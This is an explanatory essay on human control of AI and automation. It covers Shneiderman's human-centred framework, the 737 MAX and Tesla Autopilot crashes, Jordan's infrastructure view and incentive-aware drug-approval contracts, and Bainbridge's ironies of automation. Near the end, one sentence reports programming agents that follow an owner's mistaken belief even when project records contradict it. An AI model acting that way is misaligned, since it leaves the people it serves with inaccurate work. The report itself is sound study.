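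The design in the top right, which Shneiderman prefers, adds sensors and machine learning to choose doses that suit the patient and the disease. It also explains to patients why the limits matter. A hospital control centre monitors hundreds of pumps, deals with power cuts and other failures, and reviews the records to improve the next model. Shneiderman (2021) labelled this version "patient-guided & clinician-monitored" in slides for a talk.

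However, the preferred design may not give patients more control than the simple trigger. With the trigger, patients influence the size, frequency and total amount of their doses, within the limits, whereas in the preferred design the machine chooses the size. Patients give up some control in return for a better dose, which looks like the old trade-off between automation and human control. Overall human control stays high only because clinicians can now watch and intervene. The framework has a single axis for human control, so it can't show that control has passed from one person to another.

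### What makes a control usable

A person can have every switch they need and still not know which to press. Shneiderman therefore adds six rules for interfaces, which he calls the Prometheus Principles. His descriptions of lifts and phone cameras illustrate most of them:

| Principle | Lift | Phone camera |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent ways to form, express and revise an intention | Up and down buttons outside, floor buttons inside | One large button, with settings for flash, portrait or panorama |
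| A continuous display of the relevant objects and actions | The current floor | A live preview of the picture |
| Quick, gradual and reversible actions | The passenger can choose another floor | The user can zoom in and out, or adjust brightness afterwards |
| Feedback on every action | The button lights up | The preview changes at once |
| Signs of progress | The floor number changes | Rarely needed, since most pictures take an instant |
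| A report when the task is complete | A tone sounds and the door opens | The finished picture appears |

Lifts and cameras both do a lot that the user never sees. A lift's software moves empty cars to where it expects passengers at that time of day, and opens the doors only at a floor. Backup systems stop the car from falling if a cable breaks. Firefighters and removal crews have override controls. A camera adjusts aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands. Sometimes it focuses on a bush in front of the person being photographed, but the user can see the mistake in the preview and correct it by tapping the person's face there.

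The camera example shows why Shneiderman emphasizes displays. Users can control the focus without understanding the software, as long as they can see that the result is wrong and fix it quickly. Such control is easy to achieve with a camera because a bad photograph is obvious and harmless, but it is harder when a mistake is difficult to notice or the first one can't be undone.

### Tools, appliances and control rooms

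Shneiderman thinks the field's metaphors lead designers away from such interfaces. An outline of his 2022 book from the University of Maryland pairs each of four familiar ideas with an alternative:

- **Supertools** instead of intelligent agents. These extend what a user can do through rich displays and direct control. Examples are digital cameras and the Bloomberg Terminal, which financial traders use.
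- **Tele-bots** instead of teammates. A person operates these machines from a distance, as surgeons do with the Da Vinci surgical robot and NASA does with its Mars rovers.
- **Control centres** instead of assured autonomy. Operators oversee many automated systems from one room and step in when necessary, as in hospitals and transport networks.
- **Active appliances** instead of social robots. A dishwasher or rice cooker does a well-defined job by itself after the user has chosen the settings.

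In the 2021 essay, Shneiderman contrasts a robot that clears an older person's dinner table with a small dishwasher built into the table. The robot does the whole job while the person waits. With the dishwasher, the person still does the task by sliding the plates in.

He refuses to call computers teammates, collaborators or partners. Human teammates share responsibility for the result, and a computer can't, so these words obscure who is accountable for a failure. He thinks the usual phrase "human in the loop" treats people as something added reluctantly to a machine, so he reverses it to "Humans in the group; computers in the loop".

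A change of name may achieve little by itself. A Mars rover can make some movements without a person steering it, whether or not it is called a tele-bot. Shneiderman's slides list an implanted pacemaker as an active appliance, although the patient makes no choices from beat to beat. But metaphors can influence what designers build. Someone designing a teammate may work on its conversation, while someone designing a control room will work on the displays and the override.

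### Engineering, management and oversight

Good interfaces aren't enough if a company hides faults or skips tests, so Shneiderman adds three layers of governance, described in *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (2020). Engineering teams should make systems reliable through audit trails, sound software workflows, testing, bias checks and explainable interfaces. Organisations should build a safety culture through committed leaders, suitable hiring and training, internal review boards, industry standards and extensive reporting of failures and near misses. Independent bodies should then certify that the result is trustworthy.

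Shneiderman models much of this on civil aviation. He wants every robot to have the equivalent of a flight data recorder, so that investigators can find out afterwards what happened. His independent overseers include government regulators, accounting firms that audit companies, and insurers, which have to pay when products fail. Under this approach, people exercise much of their control before or after a system is used. For example, passengers have no choice about whether an airbag deploys, but engineers, managers and regulators can still study its failures and change the next design.

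### What happened on the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight software that could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. In Shneiderman's account, the designers thought the system could not fail, left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. The official findings support only part of this account.

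The claim about the manual is accurate. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that pilots initially didn't know about MCAS because their materials no longer mentioned it. Boeing had also rejected an indicator light for it. The company sent airlines a message describing the system in November 2018, after the Lion Air crash.

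According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing's safety analysis considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. The claim that the designers thought MCAS could not fail is therefore too strong. Boeing rated mistaken activation a "major" hazard, meaning that it was unlikely but could reduce the crew's control or increase their workload. It assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the fault and correct it.

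That assumption was wrong. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. On the accident flights, a false reading from that sensor also set off several alarms, including a shaking control column and warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing's simulator tests had left out these alarms, so the test pilots faced a much simpler problem than the crews did.

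The claim about manual override is partly right. Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS at any time with switches on the control wheel, but it could activate again five seconds later. Two other switches cut electric power to the tail mechanism, and Boeing relied on an existing emergency procedure that used them. Boeing had given pilots no training on MCAS itself, so the Lion Air crew had to recognise that an unfamiliar fault called for a procedure they already knew.

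A crew had managed this on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, with the help of a third pilot in the cockpit. Afterwards the captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches. The next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control of the aircraft. This supports Shneiderman's demand for thorough reporting of near misses. On the Ethiopian flight, the crew discussed the switches and apparently used them. But the nose was already too low, so they had to keep pulling back to hold the aircraft level. About half a minute before impact, the power seems to have been on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

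MCAS is a strange example of too much automation, since it operated only when pilots were flying manually and they had two ways to stop it. But the crews had much less control in practice than in principle, because the Lion Air pilots didn't know the system existed and neither crew had a light showing when it was active. The case is therefore better evidence for Shneiderman's interface principles than for his chart. It also shows the danger of relying on people as a safeguard without checking how they will respond under pressure.

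The case also creates a difficulty for his third layer, because an overseer that is legally independent may not act independently. Shneiderman lists the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, among the independent bodies that can build trust. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that the FAA's oversight was grossly insufficient and blamed regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulator.

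### What happened in the Tesla crash

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit the side of a lorry that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, and went underneath the trailer. The driver, Joshua Brown, died. He had turned on Autopilot, a set of Tesla features that included automatic steering and cruise control. According to New Equipment Digest, his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes he used it. Fortune (2017) reported that the car had repeatedly warned him to put them back.

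In discussing the crash, Shneiderman argues that the name Autopilot encouraged drivers to expect too much and that the designers let them ignore safety warnings. He also quotes the NTSB's report as criticising automation introduced "because we can", and takes this as a finding of excessive automation.

The official findings support the point about warnings. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) lists the probable causes as the lorry driver's failure to give way and Brown's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. It also says Autopilot's design contributed by letting him stop paying attention to the driving for long periods. The car monitored attention through the force on the steering wheel, which is a poor measure because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

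The words "because we can" come from a separate statement by one board member, Christopher Hart, which the chairman joined, and not from the board's findings. Hart agreed that the name Autopilot could mislead ordinary drivers, and he objected to introducing automation without enough thought for the people using it. But he accepted the goal of eventually replacing the driver, which Shneiderman rejects, and wrote that automation could save tens of thousands of lives a year this way.

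Shneiderman's later account of the crash is also doubtful. He said in the 2021 essay that the car could not distinguish a white truck from the sky, but the NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path. Better image recognition might fix a confusion between truck and sky, but if people use a system outside the conditions it was built for, the remedy is to limit where they can use it.

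The board recommended such a limit, along with better detection of whether drivers are paying attention. The limit, like the oven lock, would take a choice away from the user. The car let the automation do too much and also gave the driver too much freedom over when to use it, so the two dangers at the edges of Shneiderman's chart can occur together. The board also found that nobody could analyse the car's data without the manufacturer's help, and asked for a standard set of records, similar to the flight recorder that Shneiderman wants.

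### When the machine is faster or knows more

Designers can choose the levels of automation and human control separately on a chart, but in use, automation can weaken human control. Shneiderman acknowledges two ways this happens: people lose skills they no longer practise, and they find it hard to stay alert when they seldom have to do anything. Brown's steering wheel and brakes worked, but long periods without having to use them made him less likely to use them in time.

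An automated system can also act too fast for a person to prevent harm. The person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it and act before the damage becomes permanent. If that takes 35 seconds and the damage takes 20, the person can't prevent it, however good the controls are. Shneiderman points out that high-frequency trading programs have lost billions of dollars within minutes, but that market managers can often repair the damage if they have adequate logs. Repairing damage afterwards works for trades that people can reverse, but it can't protect the passengers of an aircraft.

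A faster system also makes more decisions. If the bank's computer blocks 20 payments an hour and the clerk needs three minutes to check each, the clerk can check them all. If it blocks 2,000, the clerk can check only 1 per cent. The bank could still change the rules, switch the system off or unblock payments when customers complain. Human control is therefore as high as before if it means control over the rules, but has almost vanished if it means control over individual payments.

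The framework can't settle this question because it has no way to measure either axis. Shneiderman lists objective measures of control and autonomy as a task for future research. Without them, even his own examples are hard to place. He puts the lift near the top right, where automation and human control are both high, although a passenger chooses the floor and little else. A designer could describe almost any product this way by choosing which decisions to count. Experiments are also needed to find out whether keeping people in control improves results.

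When a machine knows more than its user, an uninformed veto can do harm, as the earlier calculations with a fallible person showed. Shneiderman has two answers. If designers know in advance that the machine will have better information, they can install a lock, such as the one on reverse thrusters. Otherwise, the machine should show people what they need to know. Garber and colleagues similarly found that an assistant able to report everything it observes can safely leave the decision to the person. Shneiderman's second answer is less convincing when there is too much information for anyone to absorb in time.

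### Attempts to repair the idea

Liu and Xu (2025), writing in Shneiderman's tradition, argue in *Human-controllable AI* that autonomous systems now act faster than people can react and make decisions that are hard to understand, so direct supervision is often impossible. They propose "meaningful human control", an idea from debates about autonomous weapons. It requires that people can understand a system's decisions, intervene effectively and be held responsible for the results. This is more demanding than having a switch, and the 737 MAX would have failed the test at the time of the Lion Air crash because its pilots didn't know that MCAS existed.

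Liu and Xu would match the form of control to the risk. AI could decide alone on routine matters such as data entry, propose decisions under supervision when the risk is moderate, and only support a human decision when the risk is high. This brings back something like Sheridan and Verplank's levels, with a different level for each kind of task. It also conflicts with Shneiderman's bottom-right region, since an airbag is a high-risk device that can't wait for a human decision. A workable rule would have to account for how bad a mistake would be, how easily people could reverse it, and how much time is available. Liu and Xu concede that meaningful human control still has no agreed definition, so the problem of measuring it remains.

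The review *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* moves further from Shneiderman's original position. It describes AI systems as tools and possible collaborators, because some can now start actions themselves in response to a person's behaviour or circumstances. It also labels the horizontal axis of his chart "AI autonomy", where he had mostly written "automation". This change matters because a person can direct a machine that does most of the work, but can't closely direct one that acts without human direction.

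The review accepts collaboration as long as people keep the leading role and the final authority, and it reads Shneiderman's metaphors as allowing teammates on the same condition. But final authority does little good if people can't tell when to use it. The Lion Air pilots, for example, had the authority to switch MCAS off but didn't know the plane had it.

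## What would it mean to build infrastructure instead of agents?

Shneiderman's remedies concern a person using a machine. Michael Jordan's 2018 essay starts from a harm that better controls on the machine would not have prevented. About fourteen years earlier, when his wife was pregnant, an ultrasound showed white spots around the heart of the fetus. A geneticist told the couple that the spots were a marker for Down's syndrome and that the risk was now 1 in 20. Amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus, could show whether it had the syndrome, but the test had roughly a 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus.

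Jordan traced the 1 in 20 figure to a British study from about a decade earlier. The hospital's scanner had a few hundred more pixels per square inch than the one in the study, so he suspected the spots were noise that the older machine would not have shown. When he told the geneticist, she said this explained why Down's diagnoses had gone up a few years before, when the new machine arrived. The couple declined the test and had a healthy daughter. The rise in diagnoses is better evidence for his suspicion than the birth is, since a healthy baby was likely even at 1 in 20.

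A sharper picture can make a risk figure wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the old scanner showed spots in 1,000 pregnancies, and 50 of the babies had Down's syndrome, which is 1 in 20. The new scanner shows spots in the same 1,000 pregnancies and specks of noise in 4,000 others. If those 4,000 have an ordinary risk of 1 in 200, they add 20 cases. The true risk for somebody with spots is now 70 in 5,000, or about 1 in 71, but doctors still quote 1 in 20. If all 5,000 women have amniocentesis, about 17 will lose the pregnancy, about 13 of them after a test prompted only by noise.

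Nobody in the story made an obvious mistake. The study's results were correct for the scanner it used, the new scanner was better, and the geneticist quoted a published figure. The failure was in what database researchers call provenance: where data came from, what people inferred from it, and whether the inference still applies. Jordan roughly estimated that thousands of people around the world had received the same diagnosis that day, and that some babies had died needlessly. He gives no data for this estimate, but his discovery protected only one family, and every other clinic with a new scanner still had the old figure.

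### Three aims under one name

Jordan thinks the word "AI" conflates three aims, which the example of the scan helps separate. Human-imitative AI, which aims at human-level intelligence, might replace the geneticist with a machine that reads the scan and advises the parents.

Intelligence augmentation would keep the geneticist and might give her a search tool that finds the British study in seconds. This aim is about as old as AI. According to Siddarth and colleagues, the engineer Douglas Engelbart founded a project on "Augmenting Human Intellect" in 1962 because early enthusiasm for AI worried him. In 1968 his team demonstrated on-screen windows and the mouse.

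Intelligent infrastructure would serve every clinic at once. In Jordan's medical version, information would flow between doctors, laboratories, devices and the research literature, and the system would track how reliable and relevant each result was, much as banks track payments. The risk figure would come with a record of which scanner its data came from. If several clinics reported a jump in diagnoses after buying new machines, the system would send a warning.

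Building this kind of infrastructure involves problems that don't come up when the aim is to imitate one person. The records change quickly and contradict each other. There is plenty of data about a few patients but very little about most. Hospitals and companies may refuse to share their data because they compete or the law forbids it, so the designers also have to give them a reason to take part.

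### Why not build the intelligent machine first?

Jordan argues that success in human-imitative AI is neither sufficient nor necessary for the other two jobs. This is his answer to the objection that a machine with human-level intelligence could do them as well.

Jordan uses self-driving cars to argue that matching human ability is not sufficient for building good infrastructure. A car that drove exactly as well as a person would leave the roads much as they are, full of separate drivers who look ahead and pay varying amounts of attention. Like Shneiderman, Jordan expects a good automated transport system to resemble air-traffic control, with vehicles exchanging data, a design that has little to do with human driving skill.

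He argues from history that engineers don't need to build human-like agents first. Civil engineers learned to build bridges without first trying to create an artificial bricklayer, and chemical engineers learned to build factories without first creating an artificial chemist to design them. He adds that people are a strange model for the task because they did not evolve to make decisions for millions of others with patchy data.

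The argument against necessity shows only that engineers can build infrastructure without human-level AI, as they had already done with search engines and payment networks. Whether this is the quickest way depends on how soon human-level AI arrives, and in 2018 Jordan thought it was very far off.

In *An Alternative View on AI*, slides for a talk, Jordan (2023) suggests that researchers in the 1950s made autonomy a goal without much thought, because a machine still tethered to a person gave its makers no "bragging rights" about intelligence. Given the dangers, he calls autonomy "a secondary goal at best".

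### Many agents, and not enough seats

Jordan's alternative begins with a weakness in recommendation systems. Each recommendation may be an excellent prediction of what one person would like, but problems can arise when many people follow the same one. A website can recommend the same film to a million people without harming any of them. But if it recommends the same restaurant to them all, most won't get a table, and if it sends every driver down the same street, it creates a traffic jam.

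Better prediction doesn't solve this, because somebody has to decide who gets the scarce seats. Markets are one way to decide. A half-empty restaurant can offer a discount, and somebody late for a flight might pay for a faster route. Jordan therefore wants engineers to combine machine learning with microeconomics, the study of how individuals and firms choose and trade.

Building infrastructure doesn't get rid of agents in the textbook sense. Drivers, restaurants, companies and learning programs all perceive their surroundings and act. Engineers instead design a set of rules for many such agents. Unlike the machine in an assistance game, these agents have their own, different interests, and one of them may have a good reason to hide what it knows.

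### How to make a useless drug unprofitable

His best-developed example is drug approval. A company often has a fair idea of whether its drug works, from earlier research, and the regulator doesn't. Suppose a trial costs $20 million and the regulator approves any drug that passes a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate, so that one useless drug in twenty passes by luck. If approval is worth $200 million, the maker of a useless drug expects

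0.05 × $200 million − $20 million = −$10 million,

and stays away. If approval is worth $2 billion, the same company expects

0.05 × $2 billion − $20 million = $80 million,

and should run the trial. The statistics are identical in both cases. A regulator who looks only at error rates would not see the difference.

In the second case, most of the drugs a regulator approves can be useless. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, consider a population with 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and a trial that passes 5 per cent of useless drugs and 80 per cent of effective ones. For every 21 candidates, the regulator approves on average 1 useless drug and 0.8 of an effective one, so about 56 per cent of approved drugs don't work.

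They propose a contract. The regulator publishes a menu of payout rules, each of which sets the largest profit the company may make for each possible trial result. The company chooses a rule, pays for the trial and receives a licence to earn up to the amount the rule allows. The regulator includes a rule only if the average payout for a useless drug is no more than the cost of the trial. Here is an invented rule for the $20 million trial:

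| Evidence from the trial | Chance if the drug is useless | Chance if it works | Largest profit allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 95% | 20% | $0 |
| Moderate | 4% | 30% | $100 million |
| Strong | 1% | 50% | $1.6 billion |

A useless drug earns on average 0.04 × $100 million + 0.01 × $1.6 billion = $20 million, which is the cost of the trial, so its maker has nothing to gain. An effective drug earns $830 million on average, or $810 million after subtracting that cost.

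Dividing each payout by the trial's cost gives scores of 0, 5 and 80, which average 1 for a useless drug. Statisticians call such a score an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the drug doesn't work. It resembles the payout on a fair bet. Bates and colleagues prove that a contract removes the profit from useless drugs if and only if every payout on the menu, divided by the cost, is an e-value.

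The company can pick whichever of these bets suits it. A firm that is sure of its drug, and could earn at most $2 billion, does best with a bet that pays the full $2 billion for a strong result and nothing otherwise. Its expected profit is $980 million after costs. In general, the best rule for such a firm is an ordinary pass-or-fail test whose false-positive rate equals the trial's cost divided by the possible profit, which is 1 per cent for the $2 billion drug and 10 per cent for the $200 million one. So the usual 5 per cent is too lax for lucrative drugs and stricter than deterrence requires for less profitable ones, where it keeps some effective drugs off the market.

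The regulator doesn't need to know how many candidate drugs are useless. If nearly all of them were, any contract that let the makers of useless drugs profit would do harm on average. Under this contract those makers don't apply, so the worst result is that no drugs are approved. Bates and colleagues prove that, for this reason, these contracts are the ones with the best worst case.

They then checked three simplified versions of the approval rules at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), assuming that trials cost $50 million in total. The figures are the expected profit from putting a placebo through the process:

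| Rule | Chance a placebo passes | If approval pays $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49M | −$44M | +$13M |
| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45M | $0 | +$450M |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1M | +$444M | +$4.9B |

The last rule is looser than the FDA's normal practice, though the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial succeeded and another failed. The researchers worry about proposals to relax the standard of evidence. Some of these would allow thresholds as high as 30 per cent for certain diseases without accounting for the extra useless drugs that companies would then submit.

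The FDA doesn't cap prices or profits, so it would need new powers to offer the graded licence. It could still adjust the pass mark to the likely profit, but it would have to estimate that profit and the cost of the trial, and companies would have reason to skew both figures.

The other catch is that the contract screens out only companies that know their drug is a placebo, which is how Ramdas and Wang describe its target in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024). Suppose an honest company gives its drug a 5 per cent chance of working and takes the all-or-nothing $2 billion licence. It expects to make $49 million, so it runs the trial. If many companies are in this position, about 28 per cent of the drugs that pass will be useless. That is much better than 56 per cent, but the remaining errors are ordinary false positives, which incentives can't remove because the companies don't know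 their drugs are useless.

Real trials also run for years, and a company could cheat by stopping when the results look lucky. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend the contract to cover this. They use a running score for which the chance that a useless drug *ever* reaches a level *a* is at most 1/*a*. The regulator could promise $100 million when the score first reaches 10 and another $1 billion when it reaches 100. A company with a useless drug would then collect at most $10 million on average from each promise, or $20 million in all, no matter when it stops. Their version charges the company once, at the start, which is unrealistic because companies have to keep paying for patients during a trial. The 2022 paper has a version with costs in every round, but the number of rounds has to be fixed in advance.

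### Does autonomy concentrate power?

The drug contract assumes a regulator that wants the public to benefit. *How AI Fails Us*, a 2021 essay by Siddarth, Jordan and five others, is about who gets to set the rules. They find three commitments in the mission statements of the leading AI companies: competing with human abilities, autonomy and centralisation. They think centralisation follows from the other two.

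The critics argue that when people judge a system by what it achieves on its own, human help counts against it. The most impressive demonstration then puts as many resources as possible inside the machine and as few people as possible around it, so money flows to small teams. Their example is Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, whose staff of about 150 built the language model GPT-3. They estimate that this gave each employee about as much capital to direct as the Soviet state planning agency had per employee in 1975.

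Siddarth and colleagues also use the Soviet comparison to predict how such projects fail. Central planners could not see local conditions in detail, so they focused on improving a few numbers they could see. The paper's writers expect autonomous systems to do the same, and point to social media companies that maximised clicks because clicks were easy to count. This is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being useful once people optimise it. Russell makes a very similar complaint about fixed objectives, and Siddarth and colleagues credit him in a footnote for machines that keep checking with people. But they add that this checking undermines the goal of autonomy, and that people are also unsure of their own goals and work them out by talking to each other.

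They also make an economic argument. Technology can displace workers from existing tasks or create new tasks for them. In the United States, the two effects roughly balanced from 1947 to 1987, but displacement has since outpaced the creation of new tasks. They cite an estimate that automation accounts for 50 to 70 per cent of the rise in wage inequality. They concede that this automation didn't use the tools people now call AI, so the figures are evidence of what replacing workers can do, but only indirect evidence about autonomous AI.

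The essay seems to overstate how much autonomy leads to centralisation, and giving up autonomy wouldn't by itself spread power more widely. Training a large model is expensive whether the result is an autonomous agent or a writing aid, and that expense alone favours a few rich companies. Search engines are Jordan's standard example of augmentation, and a handful of firms run them. The click-maximising platforms were networks connecting people, so they were closer to infrastructure than to artificial humans. Autonomy may still make concentration worse, because an owner who needs fewer workers has fewer people who can refuse to cooperate.

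Siddarth and colleagues propose giving up machine autonomy and building technology that complements people, lets them take part in setting its goals, and grows from many projects at once. Their favourite example is Taiwan, where they report that more than half of the 24 million citizens have used online platforms for public consultation and consensus-building. They admit that nobody has measured the overall value of such projects, and suggest that this is partly because AI benchmarks measure other things.

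### Language models as a crowd

*How AI Fails Us* appeared a year before ChatGPT. Jordan discussed language models in 2025, in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*. He writes that a chatbot seems like a single person, but its abilities come from the enormous number of people who wrote the text it learned from. He thinks comparing a language model to a culture is as reasonable as comparing it to a person. He prefers to compare AI systems as a whole to a market, in which chatbots and assistants play particular roles.

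The comparison draws attention to people as producers. Search engines used websites' text without paying, but sent them visitors in return. A chatbot answers the question itself, so the writer gets neither payment nor visitors. Jordan doesn't think this can last, and he describes the music company United Masters as an alternative. It uses machine learning to match musicians with listeners and with brands that need songs. A musician gets paid as soon as a brand uses their song, and other brands can see how the audience reacted.

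Jordan, who sits on the company's board and advised on the market's design, reports that more than 1.5 million musicians have signed up. That number doesn't measure how many musicians earn a living this way. The example shows that such a market can exist, but we would need income figures to show that it treats musicians better than streaming does.

The paper also describes a three-layer data market, in which users give data to a platform in exchange for a service and the platform sells the data to other companies. Users get nothing from the sale and lose control of their information, so they may leave. The platform could promise to obscure the data with random noise before selling it. More noise attracts users but lowers the price buyers will pay. Whether some level of noise would keep all three parties in the market depends on what each of them wants, so an engineer couldn't find out by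 studying only the learning algorithm.

The paper also returns, in effect, to the ultrasound problem. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is very accurate overall but can be overconfident about unusual proteins that have few laboratory measurements. Jordan and others developed a correction called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a model marks 8 per cent of a hospital's 10,000 scans as abnormal, and doctors have confirmed which of a random 400 really are. The model marked 8.5 per cent of those 400 as abnormal, but only 3.5 per cent were. It overcounts by 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the hospital is 3 per cent, with a margin of error that allows for having checked only 400 scans.

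A clinic with a new scanner could use this method to discover that an old risk figure no longer applied, without knowing anything about pixels. But an algorithm can't collect the 400 confirmed results or ensure that they are typical of the rest. People have to do that unglamorous work as part of building the infrastructure.

Jordan admits there is a long way to go. "We are winging it," he writes, because AI has no equivalent of the physical laws that chemical and electrical engineers could build on.

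### The objections, then and now

Jordan named Brendan McCord, who had worked on the US Defense Department's AI strategy, as one of two commentators who rejected his framing in their 2019 replies to his essay. McCord asked what should guide researchers if not the brain, since it was hard to imagine another kind of intelligence. Jordan answered that it isn't so hard, because a market is one. In an example from his 2025 paper, someone foraging for fruit may come home with none, but a fruit market can deal with that uncertainty in a way no single forager can, making the supply reliable enough to open a pastry shop.

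This answers McCord only if intelligence means solving problems, regardless of who or what solves them. A market can't read a scan or explain its results to a worried parent. But this does answer the narrower question of whether engineers can learn from anything besides the brain.

Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, defended imitation for a different reason. People panic and make predictable mistakes with money, so anyone designing a financial system needs a realistic model of human behaviour that includes those mistakes. This is compatible with Jordan's programme, since the drug contract works only if companies respond to incentives roughly as the model assumes. Jordan could reply that a model of human behaviour can help people design the system without having to run it. By 2025 Jordan was calling for research that combines machine learning with behavioural economics, which is much of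 what Lo wanted.

Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist, was friendlier in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article* (2019). She agreed that the field needed an engineering discipline whose systems work as claimed, but complained that Jordan had left out a lesson from AI's history and an important part of the engineering challenge. Jordan did not count her among those who rejected his framing, and he could accept her complaint without giving up the three categories.

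Jordan titled his essay *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. The psychologist Stephen José Hanson made the bluntest objection, replying that the revolution was here and that this time it was real, according to AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021).

Events have supported Hanson on that point. Jordan wrote in 2018 that computers would not match people's ability to reason abstractly about real situations for the foreseeable future, and listed reasoning with language and pursuing long-term goals among the major unsolved problems. Those premises are out of date. For example, in the freelance programming test by Li and colleagues, a language model given the full requirements completed three quarters of the jobs.

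In a *Nature* article, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues say the evidence is clear that AI already has human-level intelligence. *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (Feser, 2026) disputes this. Feser, a philosopher, thinks they assume an answer to the question of what intelligence is. The dispute hardly matters for Jordan's purposes, because if a machine can do the artificial chemist's work, the engineer building a factory doesn't need to settle whether it is really intelligent.

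So the argument that human-level AI is unnecessary has lost much of its practical force. People can still build infrastructure without it, but the advice not to wait for it made most sense when the wait looked endless. Jordan dismissed as science fiction the idea that AI might correct human lapses and then tackle problems on any scale. But it now seems quite possible that AI systems will write much of the software for the medical network he described. A cheap assistant in every clinic might also raise the question he asked about the scanner.

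The assistant might not ask, though. Liu and colleagues found programming agents acting on an owner's mistaken belief even when the project's records contradicted it. If the assistant did ask, it could get an answer only if somebody had recorded which scanner the study used. The argument against sufficiency is therefore stronger than the argument against necessity.

It holds up best where one side has a reason to hide what it knows. Jordan points out that the other side's ignorance, unlike a statistician's, doesn't tend to shrink with more data. Customers of an AI company, for instance, can't easily tell whether the company has switched them to a cheaper model. Chugg and colleagues mention recent work that designs contracts to prevent this, using the same family of statistical tests as the drug trials. A smarter model wouldn't help the customer, because only the company would still know which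 model it was running.

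## Does keeping people in control improve results?

Shneiderman predicts that systems with high automation and high human control will perform better and more safely than autonomous ones. Researchers can test this prediction with experiments and accident records, but the result depends on when people exercise control. *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (Shneiderman, 2022) uses aircraft as an example. Automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots fly the plane from minute to minute, ground controllers and airline managers change flight plans from hour to hour, and managers plan maintenance from week to week.

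For testing the claim, it helps to separate three kinds of control:

- moment-by-moment control, where a person watches the machine work and approves, corrects or takes over;
- control over settings, where a person decides in advance what the machine should do and what it may not do;
- institutional oversight, where companies, regulators and investigators test systems, study their failures and restrict their use.

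People who want a "human in the loop" usually mean the first kind, which also has the most evidence against it.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people make poor backups for reliable machines. She was writing mainly about industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator had to watch it and take over in an emergency. Designers who thought operators were unreliable tried to replace them with automation, but still left them the tasks nobody knew how to automate.

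Monitoring an automated system is hard. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some managers made operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer uses more information and makes decisions faster than a person can, the operator can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

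Taking over is even harder. It requires more manual skill than usual, and the operator has probably lost some through lack of practice. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner. The operator also lacks a feel for what the plant has been doing. Before automation, operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one, but there is no time for that in an emergency. The automatic controls may even have hidden the fault by compensating for it until it was too large to control.

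Better automation makes this problem worse, though it can still improve safety. Suppose an operator deals with one fault a week and mishandles 1 in 100, or about one every two years. New software then makes faults a hundred times rarer. The operator now sees one about every two years and, being out of practice, mishandles 1 in 5, or about one every ten years. Although the operator is twenty times more likely to mishandle any given fault, the plant has a fifth as many mishandled faults as before. So Bainbridge's argument is a reason not to rely on the operator as a safeguard, but it isn't necessarily a reason to automate less.

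Her remedies mostly require decisions long before an emergency. If stopping the plant is cheap and simple, it should shut down automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, engineers need a reliable automatic response. If they can't build one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. In other cases, operators need regular time at the controls or in a simulator. The last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

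A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but Bainbridge's ironies remained. The death of Joshua Brown, whose Tesla let him stop paying attention for long periods, fits her account closely.

### When people have the last word

Bainbridge was concerned with people who watch a machine and rarely act. Many AI systems instead advise a person on every case and leave the decision to them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The review required all three because a study that doesn't test the AI alone can't show whether the person added anything.

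They measured each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical distance of a score from the average).

| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – tasks where people chose between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
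| – tasks where people created something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
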